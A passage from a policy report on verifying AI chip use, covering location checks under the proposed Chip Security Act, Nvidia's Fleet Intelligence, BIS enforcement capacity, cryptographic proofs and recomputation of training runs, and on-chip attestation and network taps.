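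*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) therefore treats network delay as one piece of evidence to combine with others. Satellite signals are another option, but owners would probably have to install antennas. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest randomly asking owners to mail a particular chip to an American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. An owner whose chips were in China would struggle to meet the deadline. The burden on honest owners would be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips.

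### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make location verification a legal requirement for advanced chips. The bill's original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement (Rep. Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a longer and looser version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). In June Huizenga offered a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would apply only to chips outside the United States and would require a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether someone has diverted a chip illegally.

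The June text of the bill allows several mechanisms, though news reports often describe the bill as a tracking requirement. The mechanisms include signals to landmark servers, periodic inspections, and statements from an American-owned operator that all its chips are accounted for. The Commerce Department could choose different mechanisms for different regions.

Other clauses limit what the law would demand of engineers. The department could not use the law to require a kill switch, physical changes to a chip's hardware, or anything that reduced a chip's performance. The mechanisms would have to be feasible on the day the law took effect, so the first version would use existing technology. After giving Congress 30 days' notice, the department could also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

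| Step in the June 2026 text | Deadline after enactment | Date if enacted in mid-December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on which mechanisms to use | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Proposed rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule, and mechanisms on exported chips | 1 year | December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Last date for requiring stronger mechanisms | 2 years after the assessment | December 2030 |

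Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calls these deadlines far too slow and objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Rehman has no legal training, but the Super Micro case supports the second objection. Rehman also regrets that the department is allowed, but not required, to record where each exported chip is and who uses it. Such a record would help verify a treaty.

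Opponents have questioned whether tracking is feasible and safe. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Supporters reply that the bill rules out kill switches, and the June text also directs the department not to meaningfully weaken a chip's security. Neither clause guarantees that new software will have no flaws.

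By December the bill was close to passing. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the final defence bill after minimal changes, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Two related bills on chip and equipment sales to China went in with it. Both houses still had to vote on the package. The administration had commented on the wider group of bills but had not endorsed them as of 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

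A scandal helped the bill advance. In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job over his relationship with a woman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies the allegation. Her former employer, a Singapore company, was under investigation for export violations. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026) report in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* that leaders of both parties responded by calling for tougher chip laws. A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had got a different export bill removed from the defence package.

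### What Nvidia already offers

Nvidia has its own software for locating chips, called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a program on each server, and the program sends data about the machine to Nvidia's cloud service. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence estimates location from this data and from communication delays.

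The software can also verify a chip's identity using the chip's secret key, a process called attestation. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, this works only on the Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin generations, not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. However, Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary location check has worked on H100s.

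Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in 2025 and says it now covers more than 100,000 chips. Its use was voluntary until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require it for all neoclouds outside the United States (neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips). *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also continue to visit customers to check that the chips are still there.

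The announcement left out much of what an enforcer would need. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no deadline and did not explain how it would establish a chip's location during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia named no penalty for customers who refuse. The software also runs on servers the customer controls, so a dishonest customer could try to interfere with it. Attestation makes a chip harder to fake, but other data about the server may be easier to fake.

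A chip's location does not show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet without importing any. The Commerce Department issued a separate rule in November to stop this. Companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher.

### The agency that would use the results

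BIS would have to act on the data the chips send, and it is small for the job. Kessler (2026) told Congress in his prepared testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*, that its enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. The enforcement unit has $122 million and 299 posts in the 2026 financial year, with 25 officials stationed abroad. For 2027, the administration asked for $301 million and 669 posts, including 65 abroad.

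GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found that BIS's total funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, while its funded posts rose from 403 to 585. Much of the recent money went to enforcing controls on Russia and to a new office for technology supply chains, which left less for AI chips.

The larger 2027 budget may also arrive late. Government funding was due to run out after 11 December 2026, and The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reports that negotiators were discussing a stopgap lasting into late March. A stopgap normally keeps agencies at about their existing spending, so BIS would have to wait to hire.

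Location checks could give BIS more leads than it can follow up. If a system checked 500,000 exported chips each month and 1 per cent failed for innocent reasons, such as a network fault or a server that the owner had moved to another room, it would produce 5,000 false alerts a month. That is 200 for each of the 25 officials abroad, or about 77 each if there were 65. These rates are assumptions, but this kind of workload is why Avellar and Grunewald want exporters and private auditors to do much of the checking. BIS would have to approve those auditors, and it does not yet have a system for that.

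A good check can also save staff time. If 99 per cent of chips pass, officials know which 1 per cent to ask about. Without the check, they have to rely on paperwork and tip-offs to choose which buildings to visit.

### What a treaty could reuse

Export-control enforcement funds several tools and skills that an AI treaty would also need. Avellar and Grunewald see it as a chance to test mechanisms that could later support international AI agreements, while improving enforcement in the meantime. The most useful are a secret key in every chip, software that can use the key for attestation, and people experienced in finding chips that owners have hidden.

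| What a treaty would need | What export enforcement provides |
|---|---|
| Proof that a chip is genuine | Attestation on Nvidia's newer chips |
| A count of each side's chips | An optional record of exported American chips |
| Evidence of what a chip computes | None |
| Protection against tampering by a state | Regular studies of tampering, but no requirement for new hardware |
| Servers and keys that both sides trust | Servers and keys controlled by Nvidia |

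Of the four subgoals of verification, location checks mainly help with finding hidden data centres and accounting for known ones. Even for these two, they cover only some of the chips a treaty would have to count. The June text excludes chips inside the United States, and chips that Chinese companies design do not respond to American servers.

A location check on a chip in Singapore would give the same result whether the chip was training a prohibited model or running a customer service program. Identifying the workload requires other methods, such as recomputation or network taps, which the Chip Security Act gives chipmakers no reason to develop.

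Export enforcement also relies on the chipmaker's honesty. The United States can reasonably rely on Nvidia when it wants to catch smugglers, because Nvidia is an American company and faces penalties if it breaks the law. Under a treaty, China would rely on a company that the American government can instruct, and could suspect it of hiding chips for Washington or collecting more than location data.

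The Act's studies of tampering could be its most useful contribution to treaty verification. The June text would have the Commerce Department assess every year, from the second year to the fifth, how easily someone could defeat the mechanisms and estimate what it would cost to do so on a large scale. These studies would give a government agency a reason to pay for adversarial testing. However, the department would not have to publish all its findings, since part of its report could be classified.

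### China's complaint to Nvidia

China objected to chip tracking before any law required it. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any means of remote access or control. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* has since quoted Nvidia's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware", to claim that the bill of that name forbids the same things.

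The complaint did not end the trade. In January 2026 China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the more powerful H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. The Examiner described Beijing as balancing its need for AI chips against support for its own chipmakers. Nvidia's revenue from less advanced chips in the region was $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 there.

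Beijing's reasons were probably mixed. A security warning about American chips helps Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and the regulator was willing to let in H200s six months later, which suggests that fear of tracking was not decisive. The fear is still reasonable, because the June text covers legally exported chips as well as smuggled ones. A Chinese company that bought a permitted chip might have to let it report to American servers.

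Using location verification to enforce export controls could make a treaty harder to negotiate. If Chinese officials first encounter the technology as a tool for catching Chinese buyers, they may distrust it when an American negotiator proposes it as a mutual check. A treaty version could reduce that distrust by covering American chips too and letting each side run some of the landmark servers, though China would still have other reasons to keep its chip numbers private.

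### Engineering, law or the chipmakers

The next step for location verification is to put a basic version on every advanced chip sold abroad.

Lack of money is not holding back location verification for chips, and doubling the budget would do little to speed it up. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and that a landmark network would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Even the highest first-year total, $13.5 million, is less than 0.6 per cent of Nvidia's $2.4 billion revenue from the China region in one quarter.

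Engineering does not seem to be the main limit either. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview with Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill. He recalled Nvidia's reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so this is one supporter's account. But Nvidia had already built software that estimates a chip's location partly from communication delay.

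Scher and Thiergart expected this kind of tracking to take two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald list it among methods that could be ready in about one. Much of the difference may be because Scher and Thiergart wrote two years earlier, before Nvidia announced its own tool.

The remaining constraint is the chipmaker's cooperation, which a law can compel. Only the chipmaker can update the software inside its chips and vouch for their keys, so no donor or government laboratory can take this step without it. Nvidia made its tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds three days before Huang's public Senate hearing, while Congress was deciding whether to pass the Act. Political pressure had increased that month, while the technology had changed little. Ordinary product development may explain some of the delay, since the tool had been generally available only since May.

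If the Act passes, the limit on chip verification will probably become BIS's capacity. More BIS staff would then help, though only Congress can fund them. Outside experts could also help by attacking the system to find its weaknesses before smugglers do, and a donor could pay for that work.

The limits on verification are different for an agreement with China. An American law cannot make the Chinese government trust keys that Nvidia issued, and a larger BIS would not help. The chip would have to protect its key from a state with physical access to the hardware, which is an unsolved engineering problem. Chinese engineers would also need consent from Nvidia and both governments to examine the design.

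## What holds back cryptographic proofs and recomputation

Cryptographic proofs and recomputation both test whether a computation took place as declared. Proofs can keep the model secret but need far more computing. Recomputation needs little computing, but the inspected party must load its model and data onto a machine that both parties trust.

### From a computation to a proof

To prove that a model produced a certain output, the inspected party goes through five steps:

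1. It rewrites the model as arithmetic on whole numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices, for example, must equal a sum of smaller products. Functions that simple arithmetic handles badly become look-ups in a fixed table of correct inputs and outputs.
2. It runs the model and records every intermediate value.
3. It commits to the weights and the recorded values by publishing a short fingerprint of them. If it changed a value afterwards, the value would no longer match the fingerprint.
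4. The verifying party sends random numbers, and the inspected party uses them to combine all the equations into a few short answers.
5. The verifying party checks the answers against the fingerprint.

If even one recorded value breaks an equation, the answers fail for almost every choice of random numbers. The inspected party can also derive the random numbers from the fingerprint, which removes the need for a live exchange and lets anyone check the proof later.

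Freivalds published a test in 1977 that uses random numbers to check a matrix multiplication with less work than repeating it. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of A and B, two matrices with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns each. Recomputing the product takes a trillion multiplications of individual numbers. A checker can instead pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes 300 million. If the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, or about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime.

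Large models need a stronger tool called sumcheck. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how it reduces a claim about a sum of 2³⁰ terms, roughly a billion, to 30 short rounds of questions and answers. The verifying party handles 30 small messages, while the inspected party works through a billion terms in the first round and half as many in each round after that.

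### Where the cost arises

Xia and colleagues explain why proving is so slow. AI chips are fast at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but proofs use numbers of between 31 and 256 bits. Most proving software also leaves the AI parts of the chip idle. The record of intermediate values is much larger than the model. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model uses about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, and it fits on an 80 GB chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

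The fingerprint has to cover all of this data. With one common method, committing to 1.1 GB of data and proving facts about it takes 463 seconds on a high-end server processor. If the record doesn't fit in the chip's memory, the software has to move data in and out.

Chips that speed up a single operation help less than their makers' figures suggest. If one operation takes 60 per cent of the proving time and a new chip makes it 100 times faster, the whole proof becomes only about 2.5 times faster. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 representative accelerator designs, of which only three came with a test on a machine-learning model, and all three used an older type of image network. Engineers have therefore hardly begun to build hardware for proving machine-learning computations.

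### The best published results

Proofs of inference have improved quickly. ZKML, an early general-purpose system, took 3,601 seconds to prove GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. *ZKTorch* (2025) cut this to 599 seconds on the same hardware. Another early system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model. At that time each new token (a word or part of one) needed its own proof, so *DiFR* (2025) estimated that proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 18 days. Newer systems can prove a whole reply at once.

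The strongest recent results differ in what was proved. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved every step of a 4,096-token text from a 32-billion-weight model. Anthropic's FlashProve handles a model with 401 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a competing method, reports FlashProve's speed for a single request. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) handled a 70-billion-weight model by proving only five of the 163 pieces of the computation.

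Two other systems concern training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a finished model's score on test text. VeriLoRA, which Xia and colleagues include in their comparison, proves one step of low-rank fine-tuning, a kind of training that takes little compute because it adjusts a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| System | Weights in the model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Memory | Checking time |
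|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | Up to 188 GB in the host computer | 19 s |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, 16 billion per token | One token after a 1,024-token prompt | 59 s | About 260 GB in the host computer | 21 s |
| Lim and Yong | 70 billion | 5 of 163 pieces | 1,259 s | 2 TB machine | 46 s |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | Test score on 512 tokens | 131 s | 40 GB GPU | Under 0.5 s |
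| VeriLoRA | 13 billion | One fine-tuning step | About 250 s | 80 GB GPU | – |

Each result in the table has a limitation. Sable's proof is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights but by default checks only the last token. Liang and colleagues added up timings of separate operations instead of timing a complete proof. Lim and Yong's figure of 1,259 seconds excludes the time spent running the model in whole-number arithmetic, which was 97 per cent of the total.

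### The proving overhead of one result

Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens that Solberg's own software runs in about two seconds, an overhead of 41 to 50 times. At public GPU prices, the proof costs 6.4 cents. In May 2026 a speaker at the AViD workshop had put the overhead for such proofs at more than 1,000 times, according to *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

Some of that difference comes from how overhead is measured, since Sable's overhead would be higher against a faster program for running the model. Time per weight and per token is a fairer measure of progress. By that measure, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, although it runs on a newer GPU.

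Sable also proves a whole-number copy of the model, which a company would have to serve in place of the original. The copy's first choice of next token matches the original's 86 per cent of the time. On two standard tests of newer models, the copy scored within two percentage points of the original.

### What proving a training run would cost

A training run lasts for weeks, and each step depends on the one before. It also includes a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight. An estimate of the cost needs several assumptions:

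- The run uses 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips and costs $100 million. These figures, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, come from Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.
- Each chip achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so the run takes about 67 days.
- The run has one million steps of equal cost.
- Proving uses the same kind of chip at the same price.

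Proving every step then costs $100 million multiplied by the overhead. Proving a random 300 steps costs 0.03 per cent of that.

| Assumed overhead | Source of the figure | Every step | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Sable, for inference | $5 billion | $1.5 million |
| 1,000 | VeriLoRA, for fine-tuning | $100 billion | $30 million |
| 500,000 | Baker and colleagues' estimate for training, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite it | $50 trillion | $15 billion |

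The middle row is the most relevant, but its figure is probably too low for ordinary training. VeriLoRA commits to the original weights once, which takes between 156 and 554 seconds, and reuses that commitment at every step. Ordinary training changes every weight at every step, so the prover would have to commit again each time, and proving a step would take two to three times as long.

Proving every step of a training run is currently too expensive. Even with Sable's overhead, the cost of a complete proof would have to fall 500-fold to reach 10 per cent of the training cost. Proving a sample of steps is affordable, provided the inspected party commits to the whole run as it happens and cannot predict which steps the verifying party will choose.

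A rule about testing finished models takes much less to verify than a rule about training them. In zkLLMPoT, the company commits to its model before the auditor chooses the test text, so the company cannot tune the model to the test. The computation required doesn't depend on how long the training took. But the proof shows nothing about how the company trained the model or whether it has other models.

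### Whether proofs need more engineers or new theory

For inference, the next step is to make proofs smaller, fully secret and less computationally demanding, and then to have experts attack them. This seems to require engineers and funding. Solberg combined known mathematical tools with careful GPU programming, and Xia and colleagues mostly list engineering problems, such as reusing commitments to fixed weights and designing hardware around real AI workloads.

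Private investors already fund some of this work, because customers want to know that they are getting the model they paid for. The start-up Attestable raised $20 million in August 2026, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. Attestable claims 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-weight model on one H100. Sable's result works out at 44 tokens per second, so the claim is plausible, but no outside reviewer has confirmed it.

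Doubling charitable spending would therefore do little to speed up these proofs. It could do more to support attempts to break them, since a programming error might let a false proof pass. Anthropic's team used a proof-checking program to confirm the mathematics of FlashProve's protocol, but only tested the code that runs it.

Training adds a problem with numbers. AI chips train models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after almost every operation, while existing proof systems use exact whole numbers. Engineers and theorists have three ways around this:

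- A company could train in whole-number arithmetic, which would mean rebuilding its core software and perhaps accepting a worse model.
- The proof could reproduce the chip's rounding exactly, which is what Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose.
- New theory could let both sides compute approximately. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, describe what they believe are the first efficient proofs of this kind for general circuits, but their paper is purely theoretical.

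Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working demonstration could be ready in about 36 months if others solve the 13 open problems they list. They expect the extra work during training to add 2 to 10 per cent to its cost, not counting the proofs. The design leaves out several common methods, including reinforcement learning and models that use only some of their weights for each token. It also needs a trusted device on the network, because otherwise a company could invent a consistent record of a run that never happened.

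If each of the 13 problems needed two engineers for three years, the programme would take 78 engineer-years. At the $400,000 per engineer-year assumed earlier, that would cost about $31 million, more than seven times the 2024 hardware round. Few customers have a reason to pay for proofs of training, so the limit here seems to be a shortage of money and of the people it would hire. A theoretical advance would make the work easier, but it is necessary only if reproducing the chip's rounding turns out to be too slow.

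### How recomputation works

For a training run, recomputation has three steps:

1. During training, the inspected party saves the model's state after each step and publishes a fingerprint of it, along with fingerprints of the code and data.
2. The verifying party chooses some steps at random.
3. A trusted machine loads the state from just before a chosen step, repeats the step with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the next fingerprint.

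The sample has to be chosen after the fingerprints are made, using randomness from outside the inspected party. Lim and Yong tested a scheme in which the prover's own record determined the sample. A cheating prover could keep altering the record until the sample missed the false part, and on a small model each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. If a false record had a 5 per cent chance of escaping detection, the prover would need about 20 attempts, or a quarter of a second.

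*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a version that takes more computation, in which an auditor repeats the whole run. If the results differ, the trainer and auditor compare fingerprints at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. Finding the step where they diverged takes about 20 comparisons in a run of a million steps.

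### How many steps to check

Suppose a fraction f of the steps is false. A randomly chosen step is honest with probability 1 − f, so n independent choices all miss the false steps with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching the cheat is therefore:

detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the steps are false and the verifying party checks 300, the chance of finding at least one false step is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The chance is the same whether the run has a million steps or ten million.

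| Share of steps that are false | Chance of detection with 300 checks | Checks needed for 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

Sampling is good at exposing a large lie, such as a made-up run that hides a different one, but poor at finding a small one. A company that secretly trained on forbidden biological data for 100 of its million steps would fall in the bottom row. Sampled proofs have the same weakness. In Lim and Yong's 70-billion-weight test, the software chose three pieces of the computation at random, and a single false piece in the middle had a 1.9 per cent chance of being one of them.

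Recomputing 300 steps of the assumed run would take about 330 chip-days, or roughly $30,000 of computing. Proving the same steps with a 1,000-fold overhead would cost $30 million. A trusted cluster of 512 chips could finish the recomputation in about 15 hours, not counting the time to load the model.

Storage sets a tighter limit. One copy of the model's weights takes 810 GB, so saving a copy at each of a million training steps would take 810,000 TB. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest keeping only the latest 100 steps, which needs 81 TB. In the assumed run a step lasts about six seconds, so the verifying party would have about ten minutes to request a step before the inspected party deleted it. The verifying party would need to make four or five requests a day for 67 days.

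### Why two honest runs can differ

The order of addition matters because of rounding. If a chip that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the answer to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. An AI chip runs thousands of additions in parallel, and their order can change from one run to the next.

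Tiny differences grow during a long computation. In text generation, one different token can change all the text after it. In training, each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced.

Random differences also cause false accusations. If each honest step had a 0.5 per cent chance of failing to match, an honest company would have a 78 per cent chance of failing at least one of 300 checks. The verifying party can allow for small differences, but then a cheat can make changes that fall within the margin. For inference, the margin can be narrow. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compared compact summaries of a model's internal values and caught every changed model, prompt or number format in its tests, with no false alarms, even across different types of GPU.

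For training, it is safer to make the chips add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that this added 1.6 to 8.2 per cent to running time for a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s. Fixing the order is harder when a layer is spread across several chips, because Nvidia's standard settings for doing so then reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64 to 89 per cent. Avoiding that loss would require special software. A smaller trusted cluster must also add its numbers in the same order as the 16,384 chips did.

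### What recomputation is waiting for

The next step for recomputation is a test on a realistic training run at a company that builds leading models. Amodo's pilot used one rack of chips, and the measurements of fixed-order training used eight, while training a leading model uses thousands.

Some research problems are still open. Baker and colleagues say tests are needed to detect code or data written to fool a partial re-run. A program could, for instance, carry out a hidden task on the large cluster but skip it if it detects that it is running on the smaller trusted one. Researchers can work on ways to catch this now, with open models and modest grants.

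Money would help with scale. At the roughly $4 per chip-hour implied by the assumed run, renting 1,000 chips for a week would cost about $670,000. That is a lot for this field, but a single donor could pay it.

Funding cannot give researchers access to real training runs. Companies keep their training code and data secret, and they change both often. A real run may also stop after a hardware failure, restart from an earlier point or switch data halfway through, so a method that works in a tidy experiment may fail on it. One willing AI company could settle whether recomputation works in practice by letting outside engineers re-run part of a real training job in its own building, which would require no treaty and little new equipment. Access to real workloads therefore probably limits recomputation most, followed by unsolved research problems.

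The need for a trusted cluster becomes the main limit after the first trials. A company can run those trials on its own machines, because they test whether honest re-runs match. For verification between rival states, both sides would have to accept the cluster that holds the model, and securing such machines is a separate hardware problem.

### Activity that nobody declared

Neither method can detect work that the inspected party leaves out of its declaration. A data centre with 20,000 chips could declare a run on 16,384 of them and use the other 3,616 for something else, and the declared run would still pass both checks.

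A company could also misstate how long the work took. If it finished the assumed run in 50 days and reported 67, it would have the whole cluster free for 17 days, about a quarter of the declared time. Catching either lie would require counting the chips and taking readings from power sensors or network taps.

Proofs can make this accounting harder. If proving a step takes 1,000 times as much computing as running it, proving 300 steps takes as much computing as 30 per cent of the run. The inspected party would then have a legitimate reason to own thousands of extra chips, and inspectors would have to check that it used them only for proofs.

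## What holds back monitoring hardware in chips and data centres

Proofs and recomputation can check only the work that an inspected party declares. To learn whether its chips did anything else, the verifying party needs equipment on site that records what the chips do. Some of this equipment can be built into the AI chip, but only by the chipmaker. The rest can sit beside the chips. Any competent engineer could design it, but it has to work in a building that the inspected party owns.

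### What a chip can report about itself

Recent AI chips can already produce evidence about their own software, using the secret key inside each one:

1. When the chip starts, secure boot checks the signature on its system software and refuses to run anything the maker has not signed.
2. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
3. Confidential computing encrypts the data the chip is working on, so that the data centre's own staff cannot read or change it.
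4. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprint.
5. The verifying party checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the agreed software.

The summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* explains that such a report can prove nobody has tampered with the code and the expected model is running. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could ultimately have the smallest margin of error of any method, because they give the closest view of what a chip does.

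Current monitoring hardware typically cannot handle the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory, and it gives limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip. A bank renting chips from a cloud company can accept the second weakness, because the company is unlikely to dismantle its own servers to steal a customer's data. But a state that wanted to hide a training run would dismantle as many servers as it needed to.

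### Why a rival state cannot rely on the report

A chip's signed report is only as trustworthy as whoever controls the signing keys. If Nvidia signed a false report on American orders, Chinese inspectors would see a valid signature. American inspectors would have the same problem with Huawei's chips in a Chinese data centre. An inspected party that runs foreign chips also has to worry that the maker left a hidden way to read the models on them.

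Taking a chip apart does not prove that nobody has tampered with it. Cankaya describes an attack that changes only the traces of impurities that control how a transistor conducts. It does not add circuits or change the layout, so even an electron microscope would have trouble finding it. A commenter on the draft's forum version, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, objected that statistical tests on the chip's random numbers would expose this attack. That is probably right, but an inspector would need to devise the right test for every attack, including unpublished ones.

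Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two nuclear rivals could both trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. AI chips are far more complex. A survey of ways to check chip design and manufacture, cited in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), concluded that no single technique is enough against a highly capable adversary. For instance, an attacker could swap a whole piece of silicon inside the chip's packaging, and no software update could undo the swap.

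### What only the chipmaker can do

Baker and colleagues list four open problems for on-chip mechanisms. A university could work on three of them: finding a way for trusted system software to identify a workload that the operator has disguised, finding a way to compare a scan of a finished chip with its published design, and producing open, heavily vetted designs for the security features. The fourth is getting those designs into leading AI chips, which only the chipmakers can do. They would also have to publish enough of the surrounding design for the scan comparison to be useful.

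Changes outside the silicon would be quicker than redesigning the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a technical report on the secure processors that the 2024 hardware round paid for, considers hardware built into the chip, hardware retrofitted around it, new firmware (the software stored in the chip) and ordinary software. The software options could reach existing chips soonest, but an operator who controls the server has more chances to tamper with them.

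If a chipmaker agreed in January 2027 to adopt an open security design, and the new chip took three years to develop and manufacture, the first secure chips would arrive in January 2030. If data centres then replaced a quarter of their chips each year, the last insecure ones would leave in January 2034. The three years and the replacement rate are assumptions, though Cankaya also measures AI hardware lead times in years.

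Monitoring hardware in chips and data centres is limited mainly by whether chipmakers cooperate. Chipmakers improve their security because customers fear theft, but those customers are content to let the maker keep the cryptographic keys. Doubling the grants for open designs might not give any company a reason to use them.

### Fitting a tap

Participants at the Berkeley workshop mostly agreed on a minimum design that does not depend on trusting either side's chips. The inspected party would declare its workloads, and the verifying party would check them with devices added to the existing data centre. A separate cluster would analyse the evidence and could send out only a small amount of information.

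The main device is a network tap. Most data that travels more than a few metres in a data centre is carried as light through glass fibre. An engineer can cut the fibre and insert a splitter, which sends part of the light on to its destination and part to the tap. In its simplest form, the splitter is two glass cores fused together. It contains no electronics, so both sides can check it under a microscope.

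A splitter dims the signal, which some links tolerate better than others. Where a data centre uses multimode fibre, a cheaper type for short distances, its owner would probably have to replace the equipment that sends and receives the light. An active tap works better at the edge of the site. It can receive the traffic, clean it and send it on, and the delay of a few milliseconds hardly matters to someone using a chatbot.

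*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates the cost of taps in different places. The last column of the table applies its percentages to a data centre costing $9.3 billion, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Colossus 1.

| Place | What the tap sees | Share of data centre cost | Cost for a $9.3 billion site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the site | Users' requests, the model's answers, staff commands | About 0.01% | $0.9 million |
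| Storage network | Models and data that the chips load and save | 0.3% to 0.5% | $28 million to $47 million |
| Optical links between AI chips | Samples of the numbers that chips exchange while computing | 0.2% to 1.5% | $19 million to $140 million |

Taps at the edge are cheap because text is small. A group of 256 chips might produce 385,000 tokens per second. If each token takes 250 bytes to send, including packaging, the group sends about 0.77 gigabits per second, and 200,000 chips send about 600 gigabits per second. Cankaya allowed for 100 times as much traffic and still estimated that the taps would need only about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. This covers only materials, and engineers, inspectors and guards would cost far more.

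### From a recording to a verdict

No inspected party would let a tap send its traffic to a rival, so the tap sends only fingerprints:

1. The tap computes a fingerprint of each group of data packets and sends it out of the building. Both sides record when it arrives.
2. The inspected party keeps the original data and a list of which traffic belonged to which workload.
3. Later, the verifying party picks some of the fingerprints at random.
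4. The inspected party loads the matching data into a sealed cluster, where each side has its own computer.
5. Both computers check the data against the fingerprints and rerun the declared workload.
6. If they agree, the cluster releases a short verdict and nothing else.

An inspected party fails the check if it cannot produce the data. A rerun that gives a different answer is harder to judge, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the two computers give different results, no verdict leaves the cluster and both sides investigate.

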